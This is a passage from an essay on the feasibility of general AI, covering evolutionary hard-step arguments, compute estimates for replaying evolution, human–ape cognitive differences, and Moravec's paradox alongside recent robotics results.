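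Extinction can also make an innovation look rarer than it was. Biologists long thought that complex cells had turned captured bacteria into organelles for photosynthesis only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three species of these photosynthetic amoebas are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. Mills and colleagues point out that if the amoebas had died out long ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly never have recognised the second case.

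### What the timing of evolution adds

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter drew a pessimistic conclusion from how late humans appeared: intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than planets stay habitable, and we are a rare exception. On the figures Shulman and Bostrom use, life has had roughly 4 billion years of a habitable period of about 5.5 billion. Carter reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a planet stays habitable, that would be a strange coincidence, because one period depends on biology and the other on the Sun.

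His model assumes that intelligence required a series of "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as random events so rare that the average wait for each is much longer than the time available. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. Most planets never complete them. On those that do, the last step comes on average after a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period, which is halfway through for one step and seven-eighths of the way through for seven.

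The economist Robin Hanson explained the model with locks. Suppose people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only from those who succeed. They will have spent perhaps a quarter of an hour on a lock that would normally take a million years, about the same as on one that would normally take ten hours. You can therefore learn almost nothing from the times about how hard the hardest locks were, but you can learn something about how many there were, because a successful person with many hard locks will usually have finished just before the hour was up.

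Earth completed the hard steps to human intelligence with about 1.1 billion years, or a fifth of its habitable time, left. The chance of finishing this early is 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> for *n* hard steps, which is 21% for seven steps and about 1% for twenty. If the model is right, our ancestors needed only a handful of lucky events rather than hundreds, and ordinary evolution was enough between them.

The timing of the hard steps matters most to engineers. Mills and colleagues list the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The first four have little to do with AI, since engineers already have computers and don't need to invent cells. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If seven hard steps were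 scattered at random in time and the last was the appearance of humans, the chance that any of the other six fell within that period is under 1%.

A forum post, *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, goes further and suggests that the change from ape to human was too quick to be a hard step at all. This is right if the step could begin only once apes existed. Great apes have existed for less than 20 million years, and even if there were seven hard steps, the chance that any particular one would take so little time is about 2.5%. But if any clever mammal or bird could have taken the step, the wait was much longer and its length is not surprising.

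The model also cannot detect every kind of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which simple nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but few of them can evolve into human-level brains. The first kind to appear fills every niche and keeps better designs out. Intelligence would then be very rare, but on the planets that had it, the timing of its evolution would look ordinary.

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves readily because he saw no reason for it to have taken so long on Earth. Mills and colleagues propose that the planet was unfit for complex animals for most of its history, partly because the air contained too little oxygen. People might then have appeared soon after conditions allowed. This plausible alternative weakens Carter's inference that intelligence is rare, though Mills and colleagues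 do not claim to have refuted his model.

On its own, the evidence from animals and timing makes extreme difficulty less likely but does not rule it out. Shulman and Bostrom similarly describe the support under the Self-Sampling Assumption as mixed and perhaps moderate.

### The cost of replaying evolution

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, the argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if there is enough computing power to repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much is needed by counting neurons, since testing an artificial animal would probably mean simulating its brain. About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has about 10<sup>5</sup> neurons, as a fruit fly does, insects have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons in total. Allowing a further factor of ten for all other animals gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons.

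The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A simple model needs about 1,000 operations per second, while the most detailed models need about 10<sup>10</sup>. Models that treat groups of neurons as units need 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the simple model. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year multiplies these requirements by a billion. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the full simulation would need between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second, though the lower figure seems to be a mistake, because their own inputs give 10<sup>34</sup>. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second.

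Developers measure the training of an AI model in total operations, not operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the year-long replay would take between 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate, which appears in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Cotra assumed that all the nervous systems alive at once perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, and arrived at 10<sup>41</sup> operations over their whole history.

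The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run it knows of, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026) cites New York Times figures from October 2026 that put GPT-6 Astra higher, at nearly 10<sup>27</sup>.

| Computation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10<sup>27</sup> |
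| Replaying evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's low figure | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Replaying evolution, low figure recalculated from their inputs | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Replaying evolution, Cotra | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Replaying evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's high figure | 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

Even the lowest estimate is about 300 billion times the computation that went into GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, developers would need another 16 years to reach the lowest estimate and 35 to reach the highest. Nobody could pay for that much growth for that long, so engineers are not going to get general AI by simulating evolution neuron by neuron.

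AI developers have made substantial progress without replaying evolution. OpenAI reports in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to save many orders of magnitude of computation by avoiding nature's waste, such as selection for resistance to parasites, but could not say whether they would save 5 or 25. Developers saved at least 11 orders of magnitude in producing the abilities that GPT-6 Astra has.

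This does not show that the argument from evolutionary algorithms was right, because developers used a different method. They trained one network on human-written text, so the model started with the products of brains that had already evolved. The comparison also does not show how much computation it would take to develop whatever abilities the model still lacks.

The replay might also take more computation than these estimates suggest. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor"* argues that simulating every neuron in history would not be enough to simulate evolution, because animals also need bodies and an environment to act in. Nature provided these, but a simulation would have to compute them. Shulman and Bostrom think a simplified environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a realistic one, although nobody has shown how simple it could be. If Hard Intelligence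 is true, a single replay would almost certainly fail, and engineers would have to simulate an enormous number of planets to get one success.

### What separates people from other apes

The general evidence is thinnest for the last few million years of human evolution, because no other living animal has gone through the same changes. But this is also the period that researchers can study most directly, by comparing people with apes.

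The human brain long seemed exceptional because it is so large for the size of the body. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to check this by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most closely associated with thought. Her group estimates that gorillas and orangutans have around 9 billion cortical neurons. Primates in general pack neurons tightly, and a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms.

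On these numbers, a human brain is a large primate brain, with no sign of a radically new design. But neuron counts don't show how the neurons are connected, and they don't closely match intelligence. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. People have far more neurons in the cortex than elephants do, but another group estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion there, more than twice the human number.

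The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008) that the decisive difference between human and animal minds is in reasoning about relations. Many animals can learn to pick the picture that matches a sample. Matching a pair of identical shapes with another identical pair is much harder, because the two pairs share only the relation of sameness. Some animals pass such tests, but Penn and colleagues suspected that the animals were responding to how varied a display looks. Baboons and pigeons, for instance, do well with displays of sixteen icons but much worse with only a few.

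People can also compare relations. They see that a key is to a lock as a can opener is to a can, although a key looks nothing like a can opener. Penn and colleagues thought that only people can reason this way about the roles things play, and that this ability underlies our understanding of hidden causes and other people's beliefs.

Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared the cognition of apes and young children in their 2007 study, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two quantities. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution.

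| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

The children did better than the apes only on the social tasks, and by far the most on learning from a demonstration. If people simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better on the physical tasks too. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the experimenters were human, and a child can read a human's gestures more easily than an ape can. The children were also very young. Ten-year-olds would presumably have beaten the chimpanzees at the physical tasks as well, but by then they would have had years of instruction.

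### A small change, a new mechanism or culture

The simplest reading of this evidence is that a modest biological change was enough to produce human intelligence. There was little time for a larger one, and the genetic differences are limited. Human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million of their three billion letters. Most of those differences probably do nothing, and about half arose in the chimpanzee lineage. If more neurons of the same kind made the difference, engineers with an ape-level learning system might need only to enlarge it. Shulman warns that AI could then go from chimpanzee level to human level with little notice.

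This reading supports the evolutionary argument only to the extent that the ape-level system resembles an ape. Language models don't resemble apes, and they could write essays long before robots could climb trees, so AI has not gained these abilities in the order they evolved.

Penn and colleagues favour a mechanism new to the human brain that lets it handle roles and relations much as a symbolic program does. Carter suggested something similar in 1983, when he named "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as one of his two original hard steps. If they are right, enlarging an ape-like system would not be enough, and engineers would have to discover the mechanism or a substitute for it.

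Later evidence weakens the case. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows trained only to match identical items could also match pairs by their relation. Holyoak himself, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, found in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) that GPT-3 did as well as university students or better on most of a set of analogy problems, although nobody had built a mechanism for analogies into it. Relational reasoning may still be what distinguishes people from apes, but engineers did not have to understand it and design it separately.

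A third possibility is that most of the difference lies outside the individual brain. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people made into cakes. The traditional preparation removes most of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B<sub>1</sub>. The explorers followed only part of it, and they wasted away even though they had plenty of nardoo to eat. They were as intelligent as the Yandruwandha, but they lacked a recipe that no single person had worked out.

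Tomasello compares this accumulation to a ratchet, because people copy one another accurately enough to preserve an improvement until somebody adds the next. Chimpanzees have local traditions too, such as ways of cracking nuts, but these rarely build on one another. Cumulative culture also explains why farming, mathematics and science developed so late, which brain size cannot. People with brains about as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and nearly all of mathematics and science is less than 3,000 years old.

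If human intelligence comes mostly from culture, general AI looks easier to build, because much of culture is written down. A language model can learn from text what people took thousands of years to discover. But text poorly captures some parts of culture, such as a carpenter's feel for wood, which people learn mainly by watching and practising.

Culture also needs a learner who can absorb it. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son for nine months. Gua learned to respond to many spoken phrases but never to speak. Tomasello accepts that a biological change came first, and proposes that it gave people the ability to understand others as having intentions. Small biological changes could have made people much better at learning from one another, and culture could then have produced the rest of the difference between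 humans and apes. This combination fits Herrmann and colleagues' results better than either extreme. It also makes the apes' failure a poor guide to what machines can do, because language models can already absorb written culture, even if they lack some of a child's abilities.

GPT-6 Astra's work on open problems shows that a model trained on human writing can add to human culture as well as absorb it, at least in mathematics.

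### One learning method or many modules

How much engineers have to build also depends on how many separate mechanisms the brain contains. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the cerebral cortex looks much the same all over, with similar layers and columns of cells in the areas for seeing, hearing and planning movements. He proposed that every area carries out the same basic operation, and that an area deals with vision or hearing because of the nerves that reach it.

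Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested this idea by damaging parts of newborn ferrets' brains so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the pathway that normally carries sound. Cells in the auditory cortex then began to respond to light, and many responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a later experiment, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light, using lights whose signals reached only the normal side. When they flashed a light whose signals reached only the rewired side, the ferrets mostly went to the spout for light.

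The auditory cortex had evidently learned to process visual input, but not perfectly. Its map of angles was less orderly than a normal one, and the animals' vision was less sharp, so some of the structure must have been there before the input arrived. The experiments also involved two senses that deal with patterns in space or time, and they provide less evidence about language or planning. Other parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum and the hippocampus, look quite different from the cortex.

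The size of the human genome seems to be separate evidence for a simple design. The genome has three billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> connections between neurons, and specifying the target of each one among 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would take about 37 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore be about 600,000 times larger than the genome, so genes must specify a compact set of rules instead.

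Some AI researchers infer that the brain has a short learning method and acquires nearly everything else from experience. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who set out the calculation in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), thinks animals depend less on learning than AI researchers suppose. Many animals can do a great deal soon after birth, before they have had time to learn it. Zador thinks evolution compressed these abilities into rules for wiring the brain.

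A short design may still be hard to find, just as a 20-character password is short but nobody could guess it by trying every possibility. The size of the genome limits how much engineers would have to write down if they knew what to write, but not how long they might have to search for it.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby argued that the mind has many separate mechanisms. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), they compared it to a Swiss army knife, with a different tool for each problem our ancestors faced. A learner with no built-in guidance would have too many possibilities to consider. It could also never learn some things from its own experience. For example, children of close relatives are more often unhealthy, but nobody could discover this in time by trial and error, so the aversion to incest had to evolve.

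Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from a reasoning puzzle. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a D on one side, there is a 3 on the other". Usually fewer than a quarter get it right. About two-thirds or more succeed when a puzzle with the same logical form involves catching people who take a benefit without meeting its condition, such as drinking beer while under age. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have an evolved mechanism for detecting cheats. But people also have a lifetime's experience of permissions and rules, and Patricia Cheng and Holyoak had already proposed in 1985 that this experience explains the difference.

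If the mind consists of hundreds of evolved modules, and machines need a counterpart to each, engineers face hundreds of design problems. If one learning method can instead produce most mental abilities, they have to solve one hard problem and then supply data and computing power. The record of AI favours the second view as a guide to engineering. Developers use the same basic network design, the transformer, for text, images, sound and the structure of proteins. This doesn't show how the brain works, since a machine might use a single method for tasks that people perform using many.

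An adult brain can also have specialised parts that did not evolve for their function. People who can read have a small region of cortex that responds especially strongly to written words, in much the same place whatever their language. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors could not read until recently, so this region must become specialised through learning. Engineers may similarly be able to get specialised parts by training a general network instead of designing them.

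Tooby and Cosmides' point about incest is harder to answer, because a learner can't learn what its experience doesn't show. But a machine can draw on more experience than one person gets in a lifetime. Doctors discovered the effects of inbreeding by comparing the records of many families, and a language model can be trained on their findings.

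## Perception, movement and other effortless skills

Some abilities that people share with nearly every animal have been harder to build into machines than several that set people apart. People see, walk and pick things up without feeling any effort. Yet in *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers now call this observation Moravec's paradox.

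The paradox supports the engineering premise for these skills. Whether general AI needs them depends on how it is defined. Muehlhauser's test covers 95% of occupations, so it would include a good deal of physical work, such as plumbing and nursing. If general AI only has to match people at cognitive tasks, it should be able to diagnose a faulty boiler from a video, but perhaps it need not be able to repair the boiler by hand.

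### What early robots found difficult

Moravec encountered this problem in the 1970s while working on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, which he describes in *Robots That Rove* (1984). The Cart could cross a cluttered room, but it moved a metre at a time and its computer needed about 15 minutes before each move. A large room took about five hours, which was also how long the batteries lasted. Much of the difficulty was in interpreting the pictures, because a good image reached the computer as a million numbers, one for the shade of each point, with nothing to mark where a chair ended and the floor began.

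In the late 1960s, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Seymour Papert built a robot to stack children's blocks. Minsky (1986), in *Easy Things Are Hard*, recalls that he, Papert and their students had to write hundreds of small programs for seeing, grasping and moving. Even the rule that the robot should not reuse a block already in its tower caused trouble. Such everyday problems proved more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults find hard, and Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

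The gap was still enormous twenty years later, when Moravec (1991) estimated in *The Universal Robot* that an average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving. His university had built two computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but someone had to type in the moves. Roboticists' best machines for finding and moving the pieces were complex and unreliable.

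### Evolution, computing power and unspoken rules

Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection had time to make the brain very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it badly. People find seeing easier than arithmetic because they are much better at it, so a machine has to reach a much higher standard to match them at seeing.

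Moravec (1998) also tried to measure that standard in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* The retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, checks about a million points for edges and motion ten times a second. By his estimate, a robot's vision program needed about 100 instructions for each check, so keeping up with a retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which suggests that matching the whole brain would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. From 1960 to 1990, most AI researchers had computers that ran about a million instructions per second. On these figures, their machines were a thousand times too slow to match one retina, whatever programs they wrote.

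The philosopher Michael Polanyi had offered a different explanation, which does not depend on evolution. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but cannot state the rule they use, so a programmer cannot write it into a program. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain why computers had not replaced workers in so many jobs.

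Polanyi's explanation applies to recently invented skills as well as ancient ones. A chess master, for example, cannot fully explain why a move looks right. The explanation also implies that the obstacle should shrink once machines have enough examples to learn from, as it did for grammar. Machines may not have enough examples of many physical skills, because people rarely write down knowledge that they cannot express in words.

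### Moravec's forecast

The observation and the evolutionary explanation could both be right even if the forecast Moravec drew from them was wrong. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. They would have about the brainpower of a reptile, and would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. Robots that learned from experience would follow by 2020, robots that rehearsed tasks in simulation by 2030, and robots that reasoned like people by 2040. In 1998 he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand–eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within another half century.

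The hardware arrived roughly on time. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, similar to a single H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. The general-purpose robots are more than 15 years late, so a shortage of computing power cannot have been the only obstacle.

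The predicted order of progress was also wrong. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) expected machines to reach human-level intelligence mainly through robotics, with reasoning added at the end. He thought reasoning programs would still lack "comprehensive verbal common sense" in the coming decades. He may have been right about the rule-based programs he had in mind, but language models learned to converse and to solve research problems in mathematics before any robot could keep house. This fits his claim that reasoning is easier than perception, but counts against his view that perception is the best route to reasoning.

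### Which tasks should machines master last?

Erdil turned the paradox into a more detailed forecast. He calculated that a brain performs between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations in its first 30 years. Leading AI systems already used more computation than that in training, and far more data than a person ever sees. If their learning methods were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman at everything. They are not, so the brain must have better methods for some tasks.

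Erdil expects these to be old tasks that mattered a great deal for survival. Age is not enough, because natural selection improves a skill only if being better at it helps an animal survive or reproduce. Animals have communicated for a very long time, for example, but an animal gains little from communicating well with others that communicate badly. Computers can exchange information much faster than people.

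Nobody can observe how strongly selection acted on a skill in the distant past, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people differ. A small gap between typical and outstanding performers after equal training suggests that evolution has already refined the skill. For example, one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another, but no one's metabolism is ten times as efficient as someone else's. Machines should master skills with small gaps last, unless developers have enough data to make up for inferior methods.

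| Work | Erdil's forecast in December 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract parts of mathematics and science | Early | Models have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| Software engineering | Early | Anthropic's Mythos completes tasks that take people 16 hours about half the time |
| Novels, music and digital art | Early | Models produce all three on request, though people disagree about their quality |
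| Senior management | Early in part, with managers keeping their jobs | Too little evidence to judge |
| Car repair, plumbing and surgery | Late | People still do nearly all of it |

The forecast has done well so far, and at least one part of it was not obvious. A widely used 2023 study of language models and jobs treated a need for scientific skills as a sign that a task would resist automation. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argued the opposite, on the grounds that evolution never optimised people for science. He warned against forecasting from what AI can already do, which had repeatedly led people to overlook abilities that machines still lacked. The results in mathematics support him, although mathematics is only one part of science.

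Earlier history fits his theory less well. Neural networks matched people at sorting photographs by about 2015, several years before any program could write a passable essay, even though vision is hundreds of millions of years older than language. Erdil could attribute this to the abundance of labelled photographs, but developers had plenty of text too. Unless he specifies in advance how much data outweighs an evolutionary head start, his theory can fit almost any order of events.

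### Scoring 19,000 tasks

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's ideas to the American labour market. The US Department of Labor maintains a database of more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations. Schaal had three AI models give each task a score of 0, 1 or 2 on four measures, with 2 meaning easiest to automate. The instructions to the models included these examples:

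| Measure | Example that scores 2 | Example that scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| How much trained workers differ | Developing trading algorithms | Drawing blood |
| Digital examples available | Debugging software | Adjusting machinery by feel and sound |
| Tacit knowledge (less is easier) | Typing paper forms into a spreadsheet | Inspecting a venue for an event |
| The brain's advantage (less is easier) | Writing software documentation | Repairing household plumbing |

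The four scores count equally. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double. An occupation with one core task averaging 1.5 and one minor task averaging 0.3 would score (2 × 1.5 + 0.3) / 3, or 1.1.

The models rated management, science and engineering as the most exposed fields, and construction, agriculture and maintenance as the least. Schaal treats the close match with Erdil's predictions as support for the theory. But the models were told to give a low score to work that needs physical handling, and were also told that large differences between workers suggest a skill that evolution has not optimised. Because the models were applying the theory to job descriptions, their answers show what it implies for each occupation. Testing whether it is true requires measuring how well actual machines perform.

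Tasks that looked easy to automate on the other three measures tended to need more tacit knowledge, which reveals a tension between the two explanations of the paradox. A senior manager's work, for example, is new in evolutionary terms, so it should be easy for machines by Moravec's explanation. But much of it relies on judgement that managers cannot put into words, so it should be hard by Polanyi's. However, Schaal's measure of tacit knowledge captures only part of what Polanyi meant, because it is based on whether a task takes years of experience. By that standard, crossing a crowded room needs hardly any tacit knowledge, even though nobody can explain how they do it.

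### Is the paradox true?

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) doubts that there is anything to explain. He points out that nobody has ever tested the popular version of the paradox, which is that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and vice versa. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare their difficulty for people and for machines. AI researchers discuss the tasks that interest them. They ignore thousands that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing noughts and crosses, and spend little time on those that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting stock prices.

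A simple calculation shows how strong this selection effect could be. Suppose every task has one difficulty for people and another for machines, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so that the correlation between them is zero. If we count difficulties above ½ as hard and discard every task that is easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among the remaining tasks is −0.75.

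Half of the remaining tasks have an average difficulty of ¼ for people and ¾ for machines, and the other half have the reverse. The average product of the two difficulties is therefore ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. If they were unrelated it would be ½ × ½ = 4/16, so the covariance is −1/16. Each difficulty still ranges evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a variance of 1/12. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

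−(1/16) ÷ (1/12) = −0.75

A strong paradox has appeared even though the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. The correlation among the remaining tasks would be the same even if nine-tenths of all tasks had been in the two discarded groups. The correlation across all tasks would then be +0.6, so tasks that are hard for people would usually be hard for machines too.

Some of this selection is reasonable, because general AI only has to match people and doesn't need to do what nobody can. But discarding only the tasks that are hard for both people and AI still produces a correlation of about −0.36.

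Narayanan's argument refutes the popular version of Moravec's paradox as a way to predict what machines will do next. Moravec's original claim was narrower and compared particular skills. The Stanford Cart, for example, needed five hours to cross a room. His comparison still shows that a skill that feels effortless can be very hard to engineer, but it does not show that such skills usually are.

Narayanan also questions the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning came from programs that planned how to move blocks or played games with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or medicine requires common sense, which believers in the paradox also count as hard for machines. Narayanan suggests there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on. In January 2026 he described expert reasoning in open-ended fields,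 including scientific research, as "still very much unsolved". AI has since solved open problems in mathematics, a much greater achievement than winning at chess. But Narayanan had suggested that machine reasoning may be limited mainly by a lack of quick and accurate feedback. In mathematics a machine can get that feedback by checking proofs, which would explain AI's success there without appealing to evolution.

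### How computer vision stopped being an example

Recognising objects used to be a standard example of a skill that is easy for people and hard for machines. ImageNet, an annual competition, tested programs on photographs in 1,000 categories and allowed five guesses for each photograph. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton was wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival program. By 2015 a network from Microsoft had reduced the error rate to 3.6%, which was lower than the 5.1% of a researcher who had practised the task and then tested himself.

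Narayanan points out that the main ideas behind these networks existed in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. The field lacked computing power until researchers began to train networks on graphics chips. Large collections of labelled photographs helped too. The networks learned from examples, so nobody had to discover the rules that people follow when they recognise a cat. This is what one would expect if Polanyi had identified the real obstacle. The need for more computing power also fits Moravec's calculation that early computers were far too slow. Nobody could have predicted such sudden progress from the long evolutionary history of vision.

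Driving is a more demanding test than recognising objects, because the car has to act on what its cameras show. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) opens with a list of failed promises that self-driving cars would be common by 2020. In January 2026, Narayanan wrote that self-driving cars were on the roads and were already much safer than human drivers. The first forecasts were years too early, but it would also have been wrong to conclude that machines could not learn to drive.

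### Robots in late 2026

Robots that handle objects are the best remaining example of the paradox, and they have begun to improve quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many tests of robot-control programs. On five tests that the company has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best program could complete at least four times out of five rose from 17% in August 2025 to 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026. Performance on tasks that need precise movements did not measurably improve between August 2025 and August 2026, but it improved sharply in the next three months.

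Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. It calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the leading system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on one prominent test with real robots. Three months is a short period on which to base a one-year projection, especially after a year of little progress.

Homes are harder for robots than laboratories because no two are alike. A person who can make one bed can make another, but a robot may fail if the bed is higher or closer to the wall. In September 2026 the American company Figure reported a trial of its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes that its humanoid robots had never entered. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots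 into factory pilots and home trials*).

The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Figure had collected no data in those homes beforehand, and the evaluation was blind. This is real progress, but the robots are still far from being useful housekeepers. If each chore succeeded 56% of the time independently of the others, a robot with five chores a day would finish all of them on about one day in 18.

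The trial also helps to explain why household work has been so difficult for robots. Figure first trains Helix 2.5 on a large collection of data about human behaviour. A version without that training succeeded only 9% of the time, even with the same hardware and the same data about the chores. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore Success* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the company plans to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores such as folding laundry.

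Figure ran the trial itself and tested only a few chores, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But the difference between 9% and 56% is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that a lack of examples was a major obstacle. Language models could learn from trillions of words on the internet, whereas nobody had recorded people folding towels on anything like that scale. Evolution may still explain why people need so few examples to learn such things. For engineers, though, a shortage of recordings is easier to fix than the lack of a billion years of evolution, because a company can pay for more recordings.

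### Does intelligence need a body?

Some critics argue that a machine cannot be generally intelligent unless it has a body. Rodney Brooks came close to this view in the 1980s. He stopped trying to make robots reason about a model of the world and built simple machines that reacted directly to what they sensed, because he believed intelligence had to develop from that kind of behaviour. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that even recognising a chair depends on having a body, because chairs are made for creatures that get tired and have knees that bend.

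Moravec had an evolutionary argument for a similar conclusion. "Intelligence seems to follow from mobility", he wrote in 1984. Octopuses and squid hunt and are clever, while most of their relatives live in shells, hardly move and are not clever. Plants stay in one place and have no brains. But this shows only why natural selection favoured intelligence in animals that move about, which benefit from it more than a clam would. Developers can reward a machine for whatever they like, including predicting text, so they don't need to recreate the pressures those animals faced.

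Mitchell lists the belief that "intelligence is all in the brain" among four fallacies that she blames for overconfidence about AI. She cites evidence that the parts of the brain involved in thinking are richly connected to those that control the senses and movement. People also understand many abstract ideas through physical ones, as when they "grasp" an argument or say that prices "rise". She doubts that anyone could separate intelligence from emotion, a sense of self and other aspects of human life.

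This evidence concerns how people think, and it does not settle whether a machine could use a substitute for a body. Language can make up for some missing bodily experience in people. Children born blind, for example, learn to use words such as "look" and "see" sensibly, partly from the way other people talk. But they still have bodies and other senses, so their example does not show that language could replace all bodily experience.

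Language models are a much more severe test of the idea that intelligence has to grow out of controlling a body. They learn mainly from text and images, and they have never touched anything. In 2021 Mitchell included holding a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and these models now do it routinely. More surprisingly, they also do well at controlling robots. In November 2026, language models held the first two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system that engineers had designed specifically for the task. If the idea were right, one would expect the specialised systems to rank higher. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish everything they train their models on, so recordings of robots may have contributed, but the models still learned mostly from other material.

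The remaining weaknesses are where Brooks and Dreyfus would expect them. Robots are slow and often fail at ordinary chores, and they improved greatly when Figure added data about how people behave. Both that data and the text that language models learn from draw on people's experience. Producing them may have required people with bodies, but machines seem able to learn a great deal from them without having had those experiences themselves.

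## Common sense and knowing what is relevant

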